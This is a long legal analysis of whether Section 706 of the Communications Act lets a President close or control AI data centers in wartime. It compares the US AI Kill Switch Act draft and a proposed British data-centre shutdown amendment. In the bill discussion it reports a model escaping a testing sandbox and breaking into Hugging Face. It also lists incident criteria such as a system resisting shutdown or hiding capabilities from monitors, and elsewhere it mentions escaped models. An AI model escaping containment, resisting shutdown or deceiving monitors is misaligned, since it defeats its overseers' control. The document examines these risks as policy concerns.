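| Training split between two states | Public networks' lines to the sites | Private fiber and the equipment that runs it, plus other outside connections | Both clusters | The joint run stops, but a slower one could restart at a single site |
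| Inference sold online | Public networks' lines | Outside connections and servers that only forward requests | Whole cluster | Remote use of that site ends, but other sites may take over |
| Cloud region with email and calls | Lines and servers that form part of a public network | Outside connections, email servers and call servers, if a court divides the site by function | Whole region | Email, calls and remote use of AI stop; local training may continue |
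| Data center in orbit | Public networks' lines on the ground | Fiber serving the ground stations | Ground lines and the wiring in each satellite | Customers lose access through those stations; computing in orbit may continue |

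## What an order could require and what it would cost

If Section 706's power over wire communications covered a whole AI cluster, the President could close the site, have its chips removed, or put a government department in control. Control would probably suit him best, because the department could stop one job without stopping the others. But the government would have to pay the owner for taking control, while the statute doesn't require compensation for a closure. The fine for disobeying an order is too small to deter a large company, though its executives could go to prison.

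### Suspending or amending FCC rules

Subsection (d) first lets the President "suspend or amend" the FCC's rules for wire facilities. Suspending a rule only frees someone from a duty, and no FCC rule governs how a company trains or runs a model. The power might still help in minor ways. For example, the President could suspend the rules that require carriers to report network outages, so that a carrier cutting off a data center would not have to report it.

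A President could not limit AI training by amending the FCC's rules. Subsection (g) confines his amendments to the FCC's own authority, and the FCC has yet to find a legal basis for regulating AI models.

### Closing a site and removing the equipment

The President may "cause the closing" of a facility, which lets him either order the owner to shut it down or send officials to do it. Removing the equipment would make a closure harder to defy. Emptying a cluster with more than a thousand racks would be slow, but officials could disable it much sooner by removing the switches that connect the racks.

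Ownership would not change, and the government would have to return the equipment. Subsection (g) bars any action under the wire power "the force and effect of which shall continue" after the power expires, so destroying the chips would be unlawful.

The same time limit is a company's best argument against an order to delete a model, since the model would stay deleted after the war ends. Government lawyers could answer that "force and effect" means an order's legal force, and that a deletion order has none left once the company has obeyed it. That reading is possible, but it would let the President do permanently what Congress allowed only temporarily. The company could also argue that a model is a file, not the "apparatus and equipment" that subsection (d) covers.

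Officials could instead take the storage drives that hold the model and keep them until the President's power expired, but this would not affect copies elsewhere. Subsection (d) also does not stop a company from starting the same training run at another site, so the President would have to find that site and close it too.

### Government use or control

The President may also authorize "any department of the Government" to use or control a facility. The military could use one to train its own models on a company's chips, while a department given control could leave the company's work running and decide which jobs continue.

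Either would be difficult without the company's engineers. Wilson kept the telephone companies' managers and employees in place in 1918, but subsection (d) gives the President power over property and does not mention workers. The government might point to subsection (h), which punishes anyone who willfully fails to do an act required under the section, but a court would probably hesitate to read a penalty clause as a power to conscript engineers. The department would need them less if it only wanted to stop the cluster.

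It is also unclear whether control of a cluster includes the models stored on it. The government would argue that using a machine includes running the software on it. The company would argue that its models are separate, very valuable property that Congress did not mention. This dispute would hardly matter if the aim were to halt a training run, but it would matter a great deal if the military wanted the finished model.

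### Pausing one run or capping computation

Subsection (d) does not mention pausing a computing job or limiting a company's computing, and the Senate committee that studied the section in 2010 doubted that it allowed lesser steps. The government would argue that a power to close a site includes milder measures. Roosevelt seems to have thought so, since his 1942 order let agencies inspect facilities, a step the statute does not mention. The President could also choose a small target, such as one hall of a data center, because the statute covers "any facility".

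A cap on computation is harder to justify as a partial closure. It leaves the facility open and restricts how the owner operates it, which makes it a regulation. Congress gave the President a limited power to change regulations and used subsection (g) to keep that power within the FCC's authority. That limit would mean little if he could impose any rule by calling it a partial closure.

Control is the sounder basis for an order to pause one run or stay below a limit. A department could formally take charge of the cluster, leave the managers in place and give them that order. The government would then owe compensation, so the narrow order could cost it more than closing the whole site.

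The President might not need to issue an order. A company facing the closure of an entire cluster would have good reason to offer to pause one run, and if it did, a court would have no order to review.

### Slowing a data center through its carriers

During a war, a President could also try to slow a data center by using the priority power on the carriers that handle its traffic, as Conaty described in his article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

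Slowing an AI company under subsection (a) would be hard. The President may give chosen messages priority, but he may not single out a particular company's messages for delay. He would have to find that most of the other traffic on the company's lines was essential to national defense. Even then, priority makes a difference only when a line is congested, so the order might not affect a data center with spare capacity.

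The order would also have to go to a carrier. In an April 2025 interview, GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential*, Conaty warned that the FCC's net neutrality rules had stretched "carrier" to include internet providers, but the Sixth Circuit had set aside the latest version of those rules three months earlier. A company that sells both telephone and internet service now counts as a carrier only for its telecommunications services. The President could probably give priority on a dedicated line that a telephone company leases to a data center as a regulated service, but probably not on ordinary broadband or an AI company's own fiber.

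If the order did work, the AI company would have few remedies. Subsection (a) protects the carrier from liability for giving priority, and Congress provided no compensation for anyone whose traffic slowed. Reissman reports Conaty's view that even the carriers have no clear way to challenge such an order. Conaty suggests copying a provision of the Act that gives FCC license holders quick review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

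### Who would be paid

In the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, subsection (d) provides for "just compensation to the owners" at the end of its clause on use or control. Subsection (e), which sets out how to pay, also covers only "such use or control". Neither provides compensation for closing a facility or removing its equipment, so an owner would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

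The closest precedent for an order closing an AI cluster is discouraging for owners who want compensation. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop work, because it wanted the miners to move to copper and other metals needed for the war. When several owners sued, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed them nothing, mainly because it had not occupied the mines or used their equipment. An order taking control of a cluster would be closer to *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), in which the Court required compensation after the government took possession of a coal mine to avert a strike.

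An AI company could try to distinguish *Central Eureka*. The Board shut down a whole industry to move scarce workers elsewhere, whereas an order against one cluster would make a single company bear the cost of a national policy. Gold also keeps its value in the ground, while AI chips lose much of theirs within a few years. These are reasonable arguments, but the Court put great weight on the sacrifices everyone must make in wartime. The government would also argue that it owes no compensation for stopping a danger, as when firefighters pull down a house to save a street.

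The company would have a much better claim for compensation if officials took the chips away. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the government must generally pay when it takes physical possession of someone's goods. A President who wanted to avoid paying would therefore have reason to lock the building and leave the chips inside.

For use or control, subsection (e) lets the President set the price. Suppose a department controls a cluster for two months and the President values this at $100 million. An owner who accepts receives $100 million once Congress appropriates the money. An owner who refuses receives $75 million and may sue for more:

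| Court's valuation | Paid at first | Added after the lawsuit | Compared with accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million | $75 million | $65 million | $40 million more |
| $100 million | $75 million | $25 million | The same |
| $90 million | $75 million | $15 million | $10 million less |

An AI company that refuses would therefore go without $25 million during a lawsuit that could last years. It would have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, because other federal trial courts can hear such claims only up to $10,000.

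Many AI developers rent their clusters from cloud companies, and the compensation might go to those companies instead of the developers, because subsection (d) provides for payment to "the owners". A developer might claim that its lease is property too. Even then, courts usually base compensation on what the property would rent for and leave out lost profits, so the developer could lose months of progress on a model and recover little.

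### What disobedience would cost

Congress set the $5,000 maximum fine for a company in 1951 and has never raised it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems, which is about $5,000 every five minutes.

The real maximum is probably higher, because a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. § 3571, raises the limit on fines for most federal crimes. For an offense punishable by up to a year in prison, a court can fine a company up to $200,000, or up to twice what it gained or what others lost. The $200,000 is still less than four hours' revenue for the same company. A fine based on gain could be far larger if prosecutors could prove what the forbidden computing was worth.

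Executives would worry more about prison. The one-year maximum sentence also applies to anyone who willfully "causes or suffers" the disobedience, which could cover a chief executive who let engineers continue a run after the President ordered it to stop. The 20-year maximum requires an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, so a commercial motive would not normally be enough.

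The government could send officials to close the site without waiting for a conviction. Most companies would probably obey the order and sue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a law written for AI. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process". The announcement does not mention Section 706.

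The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9917, according to its official record. It does not appear to have advanced since, and it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Lieu's office has published a draft dated July 13, which may differ in places from the introduced version.

| | Wire power, 706(d) | AI Kill Switch Act, July 13 draft |
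|---|---|---|
| Target | Facilities and stations for wire communication | AI systems developed with over $100 million worth of computing, if a company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them offers them to others |
| Who decides | The President | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | Proclaimed state or threat of war | A "covered incident" involving the AI system |
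| Possible orders | Close the site, remove equipment, use or control it | Stop inference, cut off some or all users, shut the system down |
| End date | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | None stated |
| Compensation | For use or control | None stated |
| Court review | None stated | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Maximum company fine | $5,000 in the section itself | $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

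The bill's trigger fits a domestic AI accident far better than a proclamation of war does. In the U.S. House draft, a covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes cases without any harm, if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. The last criterion is so broad that it might cover many ordinary malfunctions.

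Under the draft bill, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses similar words only for the shutdown capabilities that companies must build in advance, not for the power to order a shutdown.

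The draft also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could cover one of the sponsors' own examples. In that example, an OpenAI model escaped a testing sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test. The government would have the better argument, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the model had left that environment.

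Graduated measures are the clearest improvement on Section 706. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and measures such as slowing a model's responses, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its records, which avoids the dispute over deletion under the wire power.

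The order would apply to the AI system at every site where the company runs it, so the government would not have to find each building. But the draft mainly covers models in use. It applies to companies that offer a system to others, and its list of emergency actions does not mention training. The draft might therefore not cover a new model that a company is still training or keeps for its own staff. The Secretary could narrow this gap through the yearly updates the draft requires to its definitions of covered companies and systems.

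A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go directly to the appeals court. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress.

The daily fine would change a company's calculation, because $20 million is about two weeks' revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year from its AI systems. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could impose these civil fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The draft provides no prison sentence, so an executive would still face a more serious personal threat under Section 706.

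### The British data center amendment

British lawmakers have proposed a power that explicitly names data centers. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would allow but not require ministers to make regulations giving themselves power to shut down data centers or the AI systems they run. Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, drafted the amendment, and its supporters included two Conservatives.

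According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the Commons finished with the bill on June 16, 2026. The Commons evidently did not adopt Sobel's amendment, because Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron later proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. Their version appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) as of August 21.

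Both versions apply only if an AI system has caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services, so neither would cover a training run without such a failure. Sobel's version covers only AI systems available to many people or to essential services. The Lords version also covers any system "operating from data centres", so it could apply to an escaped model that its developer had never released.

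Unlike Section 706, the British proposals would require data center operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing equipment to carry it out, keeping a secure line to the government and holding regular exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime, punishable under the Lords version by up to two years in prison. Ministers would have to explain each shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Sobel's version would also let the High Court cancel the requirements or order compensation, which would not be limited to cases where the government had used the site.

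The UK government opposes the idea. It sees limited value in blocking a model in Britain if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report from September. In his October 12 statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Narayan (2026) instead announced a specialist government capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords do not appear to have adopted the shutdown power.

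The British objection is weaker in the United States, where an order could directly stop some of the leading developers. But it still applies to any American shutdown power once a model's files are on foreign servers the developer does not control.

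## How a court would probably rule

If the President validly proclaimed a war or the threat of one, a court would probably let him shut down carriers' lines and private long-distance fiber. It would probably not let him shut down the chips in an AI cluster, because their purpose is to compute. If a cloud region handles email and calls as well as AI, a court would most likely treat the communications and AI parts separately. Most of this follows from the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. The Supreme Court's recent demand for clear authorization from Congress also helps the companies, although several justices might not apply it in a war.

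### What a court would decide for itself

A court would have to decide whether a state or threat of war exists and whether the target is a "facility or station for wire communication". On the first question, judges would probably decide for themselves what the statute's words mean, then accept most of the President's account of the facts. They would have little reason to defer to him on the second question, because he has no secret evidence or military expertise to offer on it.

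That independence rests mainly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984). *Chevron* had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best interpretation themselves. Spiwak concludes that courts, rather than agencies such as the FCC, have the final say on what statutes mean.

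*Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose judicial review provision is also numbered section 706. That act covers agencies but not the President. This would probably matter little, because a department would have to carry out his order and the company could sue the officials in charge.

Under the decision, courts can still defer to the executive when Congress gives it a choice. They set the limits of the power and mostly accept the choices made within those limits. Subsection (d) lets the President act if he "deems it necessary", so he largely decides whether an order is needed, but no similar words let him decide what counts as a facility.

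Judges may also give weight to an official interpretation that dates from a law's enactment and has stayed the same since. The best candidate is Roosevelt's 1942 order, which simply adopted the Act's definitions and does not support a claim of authority over computers.

In an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Conaty urges courts to examine the scope of the priority power directly, even when the President claims an emergency. The same approach would suit the wire power.

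### The government's argument

Suppose the proclamation is valid and the President has ordered an entire AI cluster closed. The government's best argument has five steps, and the operator has an answer to each.

1. **Subsection (d) covers "any" facility, whoever owns it.** The operator should probably concede this. The concession exposes its private fiber, but its argument about the chips does not depend on who owns them.
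2. **The chips exchange "signals" by cable between points of origin and reception, which fits the Act's definition of wire communication.** The operator would reply that a broad definition does not erase the ordinary meaning of the term it defines. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used a chemical weapons law against a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob, car and mailbox. The law's definition covered almost any harmful chemical, but the Supreme Court held that it did not reach her, partly because few people would call what she used a chemical weapon. The Court also relied on the states' traditional control over local crime, which would not help an AI company.
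3. **The chips are "apparatus" incidental to the transmission, because without them there would be nothing to send.** The operator would answer that the same was true of a person who wrote a telegram. Apparatus is incidental when it serves a transmission, and in a cluster the transmissions serve the chips.
4. **A place can be for both computing and communication, and one qualifying purpose is enough.** The operator would point out that the President may remove "apparatus and equipment", so he can take the communication equipment and leave the rest.
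5. **Congress wrote the power broadly because it could not foresee the technology of the next war.** The operator would answer that Congress can act quickly in a war. It enacted the wire power itself 50 days after Pearl Harbor, because existing law left a gap.

The weakest part of the government's argument is the claim that the chips are incidental to the cables connecting them. A careful government lawyer might avoid that claim by drafting the order to close only the network switches between racks, which would still stop the training run. The government would then need to show only that traffic between racks is communication, which is a closer question.

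### The operator's argument

The operator would build its own case from the purpose of the cluster:

1. **The power reaches only a facility "for" wire communication.** The government would say that "for" can mean "used for", as a hall for concerts can also be for weddings.
2. **An AI cluster is for computing.** The government has little answer when the cluster only trains models. When it answers customers' questions, the government can say that the company sells something its customers receive only by wire.
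3. **Traffic between chips is a step in the computation.** The government would answer that the switches forward data unchanged, and that the statute asks what equipment does, not why its owner wants it.
4. **A reading that covered the chips would cover nearly every modern building.** The government could suggest stopping at very large networks. But nothing in the definition mentions size, so a court would have to invent the limit.
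5. **Congress would have been clearer if it had meant to give the President control over computing.** The government would say that nobody in 1942 could have been clear about an industry that did not exist.

That last reply is strong, because a demand for clarity is hard for any older statute to meet. But the operator only has to show that the words Congress chose describe something other than computers, not that Congress meant to exclude them.

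### Old words and new machines

Courts give a statute the meaning it had when Congress enacted it, but they let that meaning cover new things. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a 1937 tax on railroad workers' "money remuneration" did not apply to stock options, because "money" meant a medium of exchange. The Court added that what serves as a medium of exchange can change over time. By the same reasoning, Section 706's power over wire communication covers fiber.

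For the chips, a court would have to ask what an ordinary speaker in 1942 would have called a machine that calculates for distant users. In September 1940, the mathematician George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories arranged for a teletype in New Hampshire to send problems to a calculator in New York, which sent back the answers. A chatbot works in much the same way. Most people would have called only the line a facility for wire communication, even though engineers had built the calculator from telephone relays.

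The closest comparison for the switches between racks may be the betting equipment that American racetracks were using by then. Ticket machines around the track sent each bet by cable to a central adding machine, which worked out the odds. The system had signals, cables and separate endpoints, but few people would have called it a communication facility. The government could argue that the cables, considered separately, did communicate the bets, which makes the switches a harder case than the chips.

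The operator would also argue that the government's reading leads to absurd results, such as letting the President close a house because it has a doorbell. Judges seldom reject clear wording for that reason alone. They are more likely to treat an absurd result as evidence that the government has misread the wording. The government could respond that the operator's reading is also odd, because it covers fiber between two campus buildings but not inside one of them. However, most legal boundaries produce some odd results in borderline cases.

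### The criminal penalties

Disobeying an order under Section 706 is a crime, so the operator could also invoke lenity, the rule that courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Lenity can matter even before anyone is prosecuted, because a statute with both criminal and civil uses must mean the same thing in each, as the Supreme Court explained in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a deportation case.

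The Supreme Court also considered a machine that the statute did not name in an older lenity case, *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). It reversed a man's conviction for moving a stolen airplane across state lines. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the word "vehicle" makes people picture something that moves on land, and that a criminal law should give fair warning in language people understand. The comparison is imperfect because Congress knew about airplanes when it passed that law in 1919 and could have named them.

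The rule of lenity would probably not decide a case about an AI cluster. The Supreme Court generally uses it only when serious doubt remains after trying every other method of interpretation. The concern about fair warning is also weaker here, because the President would have told the company exactly what to close, and only willful disobedience is a crime.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive branch must point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. A plausible reading of general words is not enough. The Supreme Court's fullest recent debate about the doctrine is in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), and the seven opinions in that case give a fair idea of how the justices might approach the use of Section 706 on an AI cluster.

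Chief Justice John Roberts described the earlier cases there. The Court had refused to read a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans, or a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as authorizing the cancellation of $430 billion in loans. In each case the words could have meant what the government claimed, but the justices doubted that Congress would have made such a large decision so indirectly.

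The doctrine's supporters disagree about what it is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power to make laws, so it can defeat even a natural reading of a statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats it as part of ordinary reading, because a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. Justice Elena Kagan rejects any special demand for clarity. If a court found the government's reading of "facility" natural but not clear, Gorsuch's version would favor the company, while Barrett's might not.

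Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, identified four considerations that the Court has used to decide whether authorization is clear. They apply to the wire power as follows:

- **Whether the government has found a new power in an old law.** Closing communication lines is an old use, since the Defense Communications Board closed a cable company in 1942. Closing a computing facility would be new.
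- **How the executive has interpreted the law before.** No known order under the wire power covered anything except communications.
- **Whether the subject fits the official's usual work.** This favors the government, because responding to a war is plainly the President's job.
- **Whether the language is obscure.** The power to close a facility is explicit, which also helps the government. Its difficulty is that the facility must be one for wire communication.

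In deciding whether a case raises a major question, courts look at the power the government claims as well as how it has used that power so far. The government could argue that closing a single cluster doesn't raise one, but if the statute covered these chips, it would also cover most of the country's computers. Private fiber raises much less concern, because a court can read the statute to cover it without giving the President control over another industry.

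### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources* concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest, during a declared emergency that arises mainly abroad. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on those two words to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs.

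Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency laws should be exempt from it. He noted that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA were still in effect, including one declared more than four decades earlier over the Iranian hostage crisis. He also found it significant that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in its first half century. Section 706's wire power has gone unused for much longer.

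Roberts was troubled that Congress could end an emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. Gorsuch similarly argued that once a court reads a broad power into a law, Congress may find it almost impossible to take back. The same problem arises under Section 706, which lets Congress end the wire power by concurrent resolution. That provision is probably invalid, so Congress would find it hard to correct a mistaken ruling for the President.

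Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. She counted 99 possible combinations of verbs and objects in IEEPA and found that none of the other 98 involved raising revenue. A similar comparison would help an AI company, because a power to stop a computation would be unlike the other powers in Section 706, which concern communications or, in one case, navigational devices.

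Jackson would also have relied on committee reports, including two from December 1941 on a law with the same wording. House Report 1546, on the wire power, dates from the same month. A court following her approach could give weight to the committee's remark about private lines and to the fact that it mentioned no other kind of machinery. Most of her colleagues would probably give the report less attention.

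Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that Congress deliberately writes emergency laws broadly to prepare for crises that are "difficult if not impossible to foresee". Congress passed IEEPA while cutting back presidential power after Vietnam and Watergate, yet it kept the broad wording. He also argued that disuse does not weaken such a law, because Congress had not made IEEPA a "use-it-or-lose-it" power.

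The government would say the same of a power last used in the 1940s. But Kavanaugh also relied on safeguards in IEEPA that the wire power lacks, such as yearly renewal and reports to Congress. He added that Congress can put pressure on a President by withholding money. That would work poorly against a closure, since keeping a building locked costs very little, but better if a department took control of a cluster, because Congress would have to fund the owner's compensation.

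Thomas's separate dissent could help an AI company. He argued that Congress may not let the President make the rules under which people lose life, liberty or property, even through a clear statute. He accepted the tariffs because he regards importing as a privilege. Running one's own computers in the United States looks more like an exercise of property rights. However, he also thinks Congress can delegate many of its military powers to the President, so his vote on a wartime closure is hard to predict.

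### Whether the doctrine applies in a war

The government's best answer to the major questions doctrine is Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the fund that the FCC uses to support phone and internet service in places where it would otherwise cost too much. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy because it "does not reflect ordinary congressional intent in those areas". He reasoned that Congress usually wants the President to have flexibility there.

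He repeated this view in the tariff case, and Thomas and Alito joined him. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court found that a 2001 law authorizing military force also allowed the detention of enemy fighters, though the law never mentioned detention. The lead opinion called detention a basic part of waging war. The government could argue that closing a facility that threatens the country is too.

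Gorsuch accepted a smaller exception: he thought the doctrine might carry less weight where the Constitution gives the President his own power, such as command of the armed forces. Roberts left the point open for powers other than tariffs and noted that the government had not defended the tariffs as a war measure. Section 706(d) is a war measure, so *Learning Resources* does not settle whether the doctrine would apply to it.

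An AI company would answer that closing a civilian business in Wisconsin is very different from commanding troops. That is probably right when the government aims to stop a training run, but it is less convincing if a foreign military is using the cluster to attack the United States.

Even a complete exception would not win the case for the government, because it would remove an obstacle for the President but would not make a chip a facility for wire communication. Kavanaugh would instead read the statute as written, and he accepted that the government loses if its claim does not fit the text.

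Two other parts of Kavanaugh's 2025 opinion support the same conclusion. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, he thought *Loper Bright* had eased many concerns about Congress giving the executive too much power. So even if he set the major questions doctrine aside in a war, he would still expect judges to interpret the law for themselves. He also wrote that officials may have less discretion when the power is broader, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A President who relied on the words "deems it necessary" to claim power over every computer in the country would invite that argument, though courts have long tolerated broad grants of power in wartime.

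### If the President acts without the statute

If Section 706 does not cover the chips, the President might still order the cluster closed, relying on his constitutional powers. The leading case is *Youngstown*. Truman had seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no statute authorized the seizure and that the power to command the armed forces did not extend to seizing private industry at home.

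Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which later courts have followed more closely, also describes a middle group of cases, the "zone of twilight," in which Congress has neither granted nor denied the President the power to act.

The government would argue that closing a data center falls in the middle group because Congress has been silent about AI. The company would argue that Congress specified in Section 706 which facilities the President may close, so closing others defies its implied will. The company's view is plausible, but Congress had no reason to consider a power over computers in 1942, so it did not reject one.

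The President would probably lose in either group. Presidents acting without clear authorization have done best when Congress had long accepted the practice, as with the settlement of Americans' claims against foreign governments in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Presidents appear to have no comparable record of closing private computing facilities.

An attack in progress might change the result. Courts have accepted since the Civil War that a President may repel an attack without waiting for Congress. If a foreign military were using a cluster to disable hospitals and the President shut it down, a judge would be unlikely to order it switched back on that day. The justification would last only as long as the danger, so it would not support keeping the cluster closed for months.

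A loss under Section 706 might also lead the President to try another law. Kavanaugh thought the Court had faulted Trump for checking "the wrong statutory box", because other laws might support most of the tariffs. The President might turn to IEEPA itself for an AI cluster, since it lets him "block" or "prohibit" the use of property in which a foreigner has any interest. That could include a cluster with foreign investors or customers, but he would have to identify a threat that came mainly from abroad.

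A ruling in an AI company's favor might come too late to help it. The steel companies won 55 days after the seizure, while importers waited about a year for a final ruling on the tariffs. The AI company would ask for a temporary order reopening its cluster, but a judge shown secret evidence of a threat might refuse. The President could therefore delay a training run by months, even if courts later found his order unlawful.

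### The likely outcomes, ranked

The table ranks four targets by the chance that a court would ultimately uphold an order closing the whole target. The percentages are rough estimates and assume that the proclamation of war or a threat of war is valid, which is doubtful if the only danger is an escaped American model.

| Target | Likely ruling | Chance the government wins | Confidence in the estimate |
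|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier links | The President may close them | About 95% | High |
| Private long-distance fiber | The President may close it | About 80% | Moderate |
| Mixed cloud region | He may close the communication equipment but not the whole region | About 20% | Low |
| Pure training cluster | He may close its outside connections but not the cluster | About 10% | Fairly high |

Carrier links are the easiest case because they qualify on every reading of the statute. A company's best hope would be to challenge the proclamation.

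Private long-distance fiber only carries signals between distant places. Subsection (d) does not mention carriers, and the House committee had private lines in mind. The government could still lose if a court decided that the whole section applies only to businesses that serve the public. A court might also hesitate if the President admitted that he was cutting the fiber only to stop a computation, but the statute leaves the reason for a closure largely to him.

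The ruling on the cloud region is the hardest to predict, because no court has decided how to treat a place that both computes and communicates. A narrower order against the outside lines and the servers for email and calls would have perhaps a 70% chance of success. It would resemble an approach Opderbeck recommended to lawmakers, which considers the network layer and the kind of measure. An order against the whole region could succeed if judges decided that one communication service was enough to bring all of it under Section 706, or that nobody could separate the services in time. The surveillance court's service-by-service approach makes the first finding less likely.

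For a pure training cluster, the government would have to persuade a court that computing is incidental to the cables that connect the chips. Every method of interpretation the justices used in the tariff case makes that difficult. An order limited to the switches between racks would have a better chance, perhaps 25%, because switches do forward signals. If the cluster were taking part in a foreign attack, judges would look harder for a way to uphold either order, so both estimates should be somewhat higher.
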